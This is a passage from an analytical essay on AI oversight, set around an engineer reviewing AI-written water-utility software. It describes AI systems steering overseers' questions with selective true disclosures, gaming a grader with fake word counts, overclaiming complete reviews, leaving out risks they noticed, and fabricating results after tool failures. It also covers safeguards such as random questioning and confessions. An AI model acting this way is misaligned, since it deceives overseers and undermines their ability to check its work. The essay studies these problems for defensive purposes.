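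Shlegeris suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether it is unaligned (has goals its makers didn't intend), whether it will end up taking power from people if they let it keep running, and whether they will be happy with the results of what it has just proposed. He expected an AI to find these broad questions easy well before it became powerful enough to kill everyone, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

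Wentworth first replied that nobody would ask, because he considers most organisations of more than ten people dysfunctional. Shlegeris disagreed. Wentworth also argued that nobody knows how to train an AI to look up the answer to a question in its own knowledge and report it. If someone asked GPT-3 whether it was unaligned, it would produce the text most likely to follow that question on the internet. This wouldn't be deception, but the answer wouldn't depend on whether GPT-3 was unaligned. Today's models have had much more training in answering questions, but the people who rate their answers can reward only what looks right to them.

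Wentworth's remaining reply, which matters most to the engineer, is that overseers don't know which questions they need to ask and can't get the AI to tell them in a way they could check. Even the question about being happy with the results leaves out effects that people wouldn't notice but would object to if they did. Wentworth compares such overseers to people protesting against a policy outside the wrong building while he talks to the official who decides it. He doesn't need to deceive the protesters, because they aren't watching anything that affects the decision.

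Another commenter, William_S, asked why an AI that couldn't tell us whether we would be happy with a fusion generator could still design one that worked. Ramana Kumar replied that people can measure whether a machine works and train an AI on the result, but can't measure whether they will be happy with the outcome. The water utility's AI may have become good at writing software that passes acceptance tests without learning what an engineer would object to.

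An AI that never considers the alarms isn't steering anyone away from them. A commenter called leogao distinguished three ways an AI's plan could lead to disaster, and they apply to smaller faults too:

| What the AI knows | Is it steering? | What happens if she asks it what to ask |
|---|---|---|
| It knows about the fault and hides it to get approval | Yes, if it does so by influencing her questions | It has to mention the alarms or give a dishonest answer |
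| It knows about the fault but doesn't care | No | An honest answer reveals the fault |
| It doesn't know about the fault | No | She learns nothing, unless her question makes it look |

Rohin Shah doubted that an AI could keep causing harm without thinking about its overseers while they could still turn it off. It would have to avoid simple plans that would expose it, such as asking them for more resources. If it avoided those plans because people would notice, it would be thinking about deceiving them. If it avoided them out of habit, training had probably selected the habit for that reason, and people might catch this during training. Wentworth thought his argument held even for AIs only slightly more capable than people.

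### The regress

Wentworth's argument about questions has four premises:

1. The engineer doesn't know which questions would reveal a serious fault.
2. To find out, she has to ask the AI.
3. She can rely on its list of questions only if she can check that the list includes the ones that matter.
4. To check that, she would have to know which questions matter.

The overseer can rely on the AI's list of questions only if she knows enough to check it, in which case she didn't need the list. If she asks the AI how to check it, she can't check that answer either, and the same problem arises with each further answer.

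The first premise is true of the engineer, though she knows the main question, which is whether to approve the software. The second leaves out other sources of questions, such as a colleague or the utility's records of past accidents. The third is too strong. People rely on a good doctor's judgement about which tests to run because the doctor has been right before. The utility could give the AI software in which someone else had planted faults, and count how often its suggested questions exposed them. The engineer would then know how much to trust the AI's suggestions without already knowing what to ask, as long as the AI behaved the same way when the faults were real.

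The fourth premise holds for checking a whole list, but not a single question. Recognising a good question is often easier than thinking of one. If the AI suggests asking what happens when a second alarm arrives while an operator is acknowledging the first, the engineer will see at once why that matters. She can also ask the question, which would expose the fault whatever the AI's reasons for suggesting it.

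She is in a worse position when she tries every question on the list and finds nothing wrong. Suppose again that 60% of plans are safe and that she needs to be 80% sure before she approves one. If the AI's lists expose the fault in 80% of unsafe plans, a list that turns up nothing should leave her

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%

sure that the plan is safe, so she signs. If the AI is steering her, or doesn't understand the software, its lists might expose the fault in only 20% of unsafe plans. She should then be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 65% sure, and refuse. Both lists look the same to her.

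She could ask several AIs and combine their lists. She wouldn't need to decide which AI to believe, because only one of them has to suggest the right question. If three AIs each missed the alarms 40% of the time, independently, all three would miss them about 6% of the time (0.4³). But if they all miss the same things, as two copies of a model in a debate may, the extra lists wouldn't help. This may be why GPT-4's suggestions didn't help the British freelancers in the previous section, who were checking GPT-4's own answers.

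William_S proposed rewarding an AI for writing a critique that makes people unhappy with a plan. This gives the AI a reason to look for faults, but also to make good plans look bad, so he expected the method to need something like debate as well. He called the problem hard but potentially tractable.

### "Is there anything that would change my decision if I knew it?"

A catch-all question like this one names no topic and is meant to cover all of them. It is effective against an AI that doesn't lie. If the AI knows about the discarded alarms and knows the engineer would refuse the software because of them, it can no longer truthfully answer by talking about the reservoir. It has to tell her about the alarms, lie, or visibly avoid the question. After the reservoir passage she had only a 5% chance of asking about the alarms next, but with the catch-all question she would find out every time,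 without having to think of the fault herself.

This works only if the AI can predict what she would do with each fact. It may know about the alarms, assume she would accept such a rare problem, and honestly answer no. It can also miss the combined effect of several facts, even if it correctly predicts how she would respond to each one. Suppose she is 90% sure of the software, and the AI knows of three small faults that would each lower her confidence by five points. Any one would leave her at 85%, and she would still sign. All three would take her to 75%, and she would refuse. An AI that considers the faults one at a time will tell her that nothing would change her decision.

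The word "anything" is also vague. Knowing next year's rainfall might change her decision, so the literal answer is nearly always yes. A frightening story about some unrelated software might change it too, though it shouldn't. And if the AI has never examined the alarm logic, it can truthfully say that it knows of nothing. An engineer in a hurry may take that to mean there is nothing, so she should at least ask what the AI hasn't checked.

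A cautious AI might also overwhelm the overseer with two hundred facts. If she asks for only the three most important, the AI has to decide which those are.

The words "if I knew it" partly address Wentworth's complaint about harms that people never notice. Suppose the software leaves no record of the alarms it discards, so the operators never complain. An AI could reasonably say yes if asked whether the utility will be happy with the software. But the engineer would refuse the software if she knew about the discarded alarms, so the honest answer to the catch-all question is different. The AI has to have learned the difference between these two questions. If it learned what overseers want by observing their reactions, it has seen them react only to harms they noticed, so it may answer as if she had asked whether anyone would complain.

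Insurers use catch-all questions too. The Australian Treasury's *Insurance Contracts Amendment Bill Explanatory Memorandum for the 2010 Bill* describes a proposal to ban them for certain contracts. To enforce a customer's duty of disclosure under those contracts, an insurer would have to ask specific questions.

### A duty to volunteer

Under a duty to volunteer, the AI would have to tell the engineer about the alarms even if she asked nothing. Insurance law has long included such duties, because a person buying insurance usually knows more about the risk than the insurer does. The insurer is in much the same position as the overseer.

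British law once required customers to volunteer anything a prudent insurer would consider material. As Mondaq's *Consistency and simplicity* explains, a customer could answer all the insurer's questions, unwittingly leave out something the insurer thought important, and then have a claim refused. Like these customers, an AI facing a catch-all question has to guess what would matter to somebody else.

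Parliament ended this duty for consumers with the *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*. According to the Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law*, consumers now have to take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions fully and accurately. Whether they took enough care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were, so an insurer that wants to know about a leaking roof should ask about the roof.

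Businesses have to do more. The *Insurance Act 2015* requires them to give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk", which includes every material circumstance they know or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to take the risk or the terms it would offer. This standard is easier to apply than the engineer's catch-all question, because the business doesn't have to predict what one particular person would do, and a fact can be material even if it wouldn't reverse the decision. The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible, which, according to the Act's official notes, rules out "data dumps" as well as presentations that are too brief or cryptic. New Zealand will introduce separate duties for consumers and businesses in November 2027, according to MinterEllison's *Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* (2026).

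The AI at the water utility is more like a business than a consumer, since it can search its own work far more thoroughly than the engineer can. Two other rules in the 2015 Act would therefore suit it well. A business that suspects something and deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing it, so an AI that suspected the alarm logic couldn't claim ignorance because it had never replayed the storm. A business that suspects nothing must still make a reasonable search of the information available to it, but that duty may not extend to running a new test.

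A business that fails to disclose everything can still comply if it discloses enough for a prudent insurer to see that it needs to ask more, so steering the insurer towards the right question can substitute for answering it. If the AI had mentioned that most of the late spending went on rewriting the alarm logic, it might have met this standard, depending on whether a prudent engineer would have followed that up.

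An insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would have refused the contract or offered different terms after a fair presentation. The engineer could easily show this about the alarms, but only after finding out about them.

### Confessions after the task

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit its own failings. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, reports whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and nothing the model admits affects the reward for its main answer.

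Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. OpenAI seems to define this figure as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused or hadn't realised its mistake. Confessions may therefore work better when an AI knows it is hiding something than in Wentworth's case, where the AI never thought about the harm.

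OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the grader. But it admitted in its confession that it had missed the word counts. The same grader judged the confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly all such failures.

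*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie. Even if a false confession fools the grader half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time. But leaving something out can be easier still. Suppose the alarm fault is complicated to explain, so a grader would accept an honest explanation only 95% of the time but would fail to notice its absence 99% of the time. The model would then earn more reward by confessing only to something minor.

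Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not confess to "questions we did not know to ask for". The water utility's AI might list the engineer's four questions and correctly report that it answered them all. It would mention the alarms only if it counted helping her make a good decision as one of its goals, or noted its choice to talk about the reservoir as a difficult judgement.

A confession is also an answer to a request. Tests in 2026 of what AIs disclose without being asked were less encouraging. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) gave four models a way to report their own misbehaviour. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that another AI judged worth reporting, and none of the serious ones. Rewarding them for using the reporting tools produced many more reports, but only of minor matters.

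In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a file that a program could load by mistake in place of a legitimate one. In the 62 trials where agents ran the planted code, they showed some awareness of the risk in 46 but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

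Some of this silence may be easy to fix. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed invented a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to their instructions that named a way to report failure cut this rate by a factor of about ten. But whoever wrote that sentence already knew that tools could fail, while the engineer doesn't know about discarded alarms.

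### Choosing what to volunteer

An AI that must volunteer information still chooses what to mention first and how much to say about it. Suppose the water utility's AI volunteers that the chlorine display sometimes shows yesterday's reading. The engineer uses her last question to ask about the display and comes away thinking that the AI is unusually frank. The AI has steered her away from the alarms with a true disclosure. It might have achieved the same result while disclosing everything if it had listed ten faults and put the alarms ninth.

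Training can also change what an AI discloses without making it less truthful. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to disclose information selectively, in the interests of the people they represented. They checked samples of 500 replies for false or misleading statements, and the results suggested that the agents hadn't started misrepresenting things instead. The researchers allowed selective disclosure only for information that the person was free to keep private, and excluded cases where the law required disclosure. A company selling control software could use similar training with less care about what its customers need to know.

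The utility could leave the AI less choice by specifying what it must report. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) lists kinds of information that a customer-service agent should disclose, including rules the customer probably doesn't know and the consequences of a decision. Similarly, the utility could require the AI to state the worst fault it knows of under each of the twenty topics. If the AI wrote "none known" beside the alarm logic, it would be lying, and a rule against false statements would apply again. This works only if someone other than the AI put the alarm logic on the form.

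Someone also has to check the completed form for omissions, and a utility might give that job to another AI. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an AI judge that a company used to check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. Its original instructions were not to flag anything in the transcript that was missing from the note.

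## Keeping the choice of questions independent of the AI

An AI that volunteers information still decides what the engineer hears about first. She can limit its influence by choosing some of her questions independently of its answers. The drawback is that these questions can't build on what the AI has told her, and a good answer is often the best guide to what to ask next.

### Questions written before the conversation

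The simplest safeguard is for the overseer to list her questions in advance. If the engineer had written "cost, alarms" on a notepad before she opened the chat, the passage about the reservoir could have interested her in energy, but she would still have asked about the alarms.

The overseer has to write her list of questions before she reads anything by the AI, including its proposal. If the proposal has nine pages on energy and half a page on alarms, it may influence her list as much as a conversation with the AI would. She also has to keep to the list when something more interesting comes up, which is easier if a colleague has a copy and expects the answers by a set time.

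A fixed list of questions stops working once the AI can predict it. Suppose the utility asks the same four questions about every piece of software. An AI that wants approval will do excellent work on those four topics and answer the questions truthfully, but it has little reason to take care over the other sixteen.

### Questions drawn at random

The engineer can prevent this by rolling a twenty-sided die. Suppose she draws two of her four questions at random from the twenty topics and keeps the other two for whatever she likes. The random questions touch the fault in 2 of every 20 reviews, or 10%. If the utility reviews twenty software updates this way, and each has one faulty topic, the chance that the random questions touch a fault at least once is

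1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

On average, though, they will have missed the fault in 18 of the 20 updates. Random questions are therefore better at revealing that an AI's work has a problem than at protecting the utility from any one faulty update. They help most if the utility can repair updates it has already approved.

They also make no use of what the engineer knows. When she had one question left after the bare cost figure, she asked about the alarms 30% of the time, and the reservoir passage cut this to 5%. A random draw from the nineteen remaining topics would pick the alarms 1 time in 19, or 5.3%, which is hardly better. She can do better by weighting the topics before the conversation according to how much each one worries her. If she gives the alarms a weight of 30% and draws by those weights, the chance stays at 30% whatever the AI tells her, and the AI still can't be sure that she will skip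 any topic.

So far, a question about a topic has always revealed any fault in it. A real engineer who asks how the software handles alarms might get a true account of how it ranks and displays them, and learn about the discarded alarms only when she asks what happens to a second one. Suppose the first question exposes the fault only some of the time, but a follow-up always does. She could spend her four questions on four random topics, or on two random topics with a follow-up for each:

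| Chance that the first question about alarms exposes the fault | Four topics, no follow-ups | Two topics, one follow-up each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

Giving up follow-up questions is worthwhile only if first questions expose a fault more than half the time. Follow-ups do let the AI influence the overseer's questions again, since its first answer about the alarms may affect what she asks next, but she will still be asking about the alarms.

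A random draw can only pick topics that are on the list. If the engineer never thought of the alarm logic, she will never draw it, however many reviews she does. If there is an even chance that her list includes it, twenty reviews have a 44% chance of reaching the fault, and more reviews can't raise that above 50%. She can lengthen the list with help from colleagues and accident records. She can also draw situations instead of topics, for example by picking a random hour from last year's logs and asking what the new software would have done. If that hour falls during a storm, she may discover a fault that nobody had thought of.

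### A second questioner

The utility could have another engineer question the AI without reading the first conversation, whereas a debate would add another AI. The second engineer wouldn't know that her colleague found energy fascinating or was satisfied, so neither fact could shape her questions. This would take another afternoon of an engineer's time.

The second engineer hasn't seen the transcript, but the AI can still influence her questions. If she also starts with cost, the AI may tell her about the reservoir too. Suppose each engineer has one question left and a 5% chance of asking about the alarms. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Now suppose the second engineer chose her question before talking to the AI, which gave her a 30% chance of asking about the alarms. The chance for the pair would then be 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or about 34%. It therefore matters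 more that she chooses her questions before talking to the AI than that she avoids the transcript. Even then, two people with the same training may overlook the same fault.

She might benefit from seeing which topics her colleague covered, but not the answers. If she draws four of the twenty topics at random, she has a 20% chance of including the alarms. If she leaves out the four her colleague has already asked about, the chance rises to 25%.

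More checking could also lead a supplier to reveal less when it addresses many overseers at once. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who informs a large audience whose members can pay to verify what they hear. When verification gets cheaper, the sender's best policy is to reveal less, whereas models with a single receiver predict the opposite. If hundreds of utilities bought the same software and all hired second questioners, its public documentation might get vaguer.

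### A fixed standard of evidence

The engineer can also let the AI choose what she checks, as long as she decides in advance what result will satisfy her. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who has time to check only one of two facts. The speaker knows both facts and wants the listener to say yes whatever they are. For example, a job applicant describes his performance in two earlier jobs, and the employer can interview only one of his former bosses.

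Suppose the software has two test scores, one for speed and one for ease of use. Each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the engineer should approve if they add up to at least 100. She has time to check one score:

| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Check speed, approve at 50 or more | 25% |
| Let the AI pick the score, approve at 50 or more | 25% |
| Let the AI pick the score, approve at 67 or more | 17% |

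With the higher standard, she makes fewer mistakes than if she had picked the score herself. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better in this case, including one that picks the score at random. She still refuses software that scores 60 on both tests and approves software that scores 70 and 10.

The rule keeps the standard independent of the AI. The engineer has to set the standard before the conversation and can't lower it to 60, however well the AI explains a score of 60. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this need not take unusual discipline. Once the speaker responds to the best rule in a suitable way, a listener who understands his response has no reason to abandon the rule.

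The rule works here because a high score on one test can make up for a low score on the other. It doesn't work when every topic has to be sound, because cheap electricity, for example, can't make up for discarded alarms. In that case, an AI that picks the topic will show the overseer one of the nineteen sound ones, and she will learn nothing about the others.

Glazer and Rubinstein have a discouraging result for such cases. Suppose the software needs both sound alarm logic and workable manual operation, and the engineer can check only one. Consider three versions of the software: one that meets both requirements, one that fails only on alarms and one that fails only on manual operation. Under any rule, her chances of a wrong decision on the three versions add up to at least 100%. If she always checks the alarms, she catches every alarm fault but misses every manual operation fault. If she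 tosses a coin to decide which to check, she catches each kind of fault half the time. The coin doesn't reduce the total, but it gives her a chance of catching either kind of fault.

In other cases, tossing a coin does reduce the total error rate. Suppose there are three pass-or-fail tests, with all combinations of results equally likely, and the engineer should approve the software if it passes at least two. The AI names two tests it says the software passed, and she tosses a coin to decide which one to check. She is wrong 3 times in 16, or about 19% of the time, compared with 25% under the best rule that doesn't use a coin.

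In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) find that a receiver who checks one dimension at random can often learn everything the sender knows. In some of these cases, the sender can even choose how likely the receiver is to check each dimension. The receiver can learn everything when good news about one dimension is worth less to the sender if the receiver already thinks well of the others, but not when it is worth more. An approval that requires all twenty topics to be sound is closer to the second case, because proof that the alarms work is worth most when the other topics are all sound.

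### Why random questions work in mathematics

Random questions are far more powerful in an interactive proof, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a mathematical claim by answering her questions. The prover may be much more capable than the verifier, and she doesn't have to trust it.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by stating the new names. But as Garg (2026), in *Proving Computation Integrity*, explains, nobody knows a short written proof that would always work for graphs that aren't isomorphic. A conversation can do it instead:

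1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell her which graph she started from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable prover always identifies which one the verifier renamed. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph could equally have come from either. The prover can't see the coin, and nothing the verifier sends reveals how it landed, so the prover is right at most half the time. In Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, a false claim therefore survives *k* rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty.

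Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, compare this to a taste test. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours them into two cups and places the cups at random. She tastes both and says which is which. If she is right fifty times in a row, he can believe her.

They also show that without the coin, a prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, so the conversation can't prove anything that a written proof couldn't. The utility's four standard questions have the same weakness.

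The coin in the graph example has to stay secret because it is the answer to the question. In general, though, the verifier only needs to be unpredictable. Arora and Barak present a theorem that any interactive proof can be converted, by adding two messages, into one in which the verifier shows the prover her coin tosses as she makes them. So the engineer could roll her die in front of the AI, as long as the AI had already finished the software.

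Her questions don't meet most of the other conditions that make these proofs work. In the graph example, every question tests the whole claim, so a false claim has at least an even chance of failing each time. Software that is faulty on one of twenty topics gives perfect answers about the other nineteen. If the utility asked one random question per review, it would need 136 reviews to reduce its chance of never asking about the faulty topic to the verifier's chance of being fooled after ten rounds.

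The verifier also knows the right answer to her question, because she tossed the coin, whereas the engineer usually doesn't and has to rely on the AI's honesty. The claim about the graphs is either true or false, but whether software is sound enough to approve is partly a judgement. Finally, the verifier follows a fixed procedure, and the bound holds whatever the prover does. The engineer might depart from her procedure, for example by rolling a 14, which selects the alarms, and then asking about the reservoir instead.

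### How to measure steering

The value of these safeguards depends on how much true answers change what overseers ask. Researchers could measure this by planting a fault in some software and recruiting engineers with similar experience to review it. All of them would ask about cost. Half, chosen at random, would get only the figure, and the others would get the figure and the reservoir passage. The researchers would record what everyone asked next and, after the reviews, count how many in each group missed the fault. Whoever sorted the questions by topic shouldn't know which answer each engineer had read.

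If the reservoir passage really cut questions about alarms from 30% to 5%, the experiment would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result with about 35 engineers in each group. It would need about 1,250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a cut from 30% to 25%.

In a small experiment, chance alone can produce a large distance between the two groups' questions. If 35 engineers in each group read the same answer and chose among twenty equally likely topics, the groups would still differ by about 40% on average. That is as large as the effect of the reservoir passage in the invented example. The researchers could reduce the chance difference by sorting the questions into alarms, energy and everything else. If the engineers asked about these with the earlier probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, it would average about 13%. The researchers could also give a third group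 the bare figure again, to see how far two groups differ when both have read the same answer.

To tell helpful influence from harmful influence, they would have to look at the decisions. With one question left and a fault in the alarms, the earlier numbers give:

| Answer about cost | Distance from the bare figure | Engineers who approve the faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| The bare figure | 0% | 70% |
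| The figure and the reservoir | 40% | 95% |
| The figure and the late rewriting of the alarm logic | 40% | 30% |

Compared with the bare figure, the reservoir leads to 25 more wrong decisions per 100 engineers and the rewriting leads to 40 fewer. Some engineers should also review software without a fault, because otherwise an answer that frightened everyone into refusing would look the most helpful.

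The same experiment could test the safeguards if some of the engineers wrote their questions in advance or drew them at random. To find out whether a particular AI steers the questions, the researchers would let it write the answers itself, about software with the fault and software without it.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments with a similar structure. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements about which behaviour is better. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive extra information, training or a differently worded question. They tested whether each method moved people's judgements towards a chosen pattern, and tried each method with two different patterns. A steering experiment could similarly use two true answers, one meant to lead engineers towards the alarms and the other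 meant to lead them away.

The researchers also trained people on one task and tested them on another. Similarly, an engineer whose AI always talks about energy might start asking about energy when she reviews other systems. An experiment that ended with her first review would not detect this.

### Removing the reward for steering

None of these safeguards changes the AI's reasons for steering. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove those reasons in training. They call a part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs. An overseer's next question also seems delicate, since nobody can write down the best next question for every situation.

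Under this method, developers choose a default answer and estimate what the engineer would have asked next if the AI had given it. They then calculate the reward for the AI's actual answer as if she had asked that question, regardless of what she really asked. The AI can still earn reward in other ways, such as by giving a clear explanation that is useful in itself, but it no longer gains anything by changing her question.

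The effect depends on what the developers reward. Take the bare cost figure as the default answer, and suppose again that the engineer has one question left and the alarms have a fault. This is how often each answer would earn the reward:

| The AI's answer | Reward for approval: ordinary | Reward for approval: path-specific | Reward for a correct decision: ordinary | Reward for a correct decision: path-specific |
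|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare figure | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| The figure and the reservoir | 95% | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| The figure and the late rewriting | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| The figure and the fault itself | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If training rewards the AI for approval, the path-specific version is safer because the AI no longer gains by mentioning the reservoir or loses by mentioning the rewriting. But if training rewards correct decisions, the ordinary version would teach the AI to mention the rewriting, which leads engineers to the fault. The path-specific version removes this useful incentive along with the harmful one.

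An AI that knows about the fault can still earn the full reward for a correct decision by telling the engineer directly, because the news changes her decision without first changing her question. The method therefore rewards plain disclosure more than hints. The loss is greater when the AI only suspects a fault, because suggesting a question would then be the most useful thing it could do.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises a similar objection to training an AI on a person's initial preferences. Its example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants at the start and then does only what he would have rated highly at that time. Training the chatbot this way could hinder changes that are important for him. It also doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence him, because the outcomes that score best by his old preferences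 may require him to have new ones. An engineer who starts out caring mostly about cost may likewise need someone to change what she is curious about.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In one, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short one earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the path-specific method, which calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. A question-answering AI trained this way would similarly adapt to whatever questions the overseer asked, but would have no reason to influence them.

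The other simulation modeled a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. The method made users' preferences change more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and slowed training by less than 15%. But their preferences still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An AI with no reason to steer could likewise lead the engineer away from the alarms by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method makes a system safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be harmful, which they consider hard to prove.

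Developers also have to estimate what the engineer would have asked after a default answer that she never received. This default can't depend on the AI's actual answer, or the incentive to steer returns. Developers could estimate her next question with an experiment like the one with the reservoir passage. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone aren't enough to estimate effects over several steps, so developers also need a simulation or further assumptions. To apply the method to all four of her questions, they would need a good model of how the engineer thinks.
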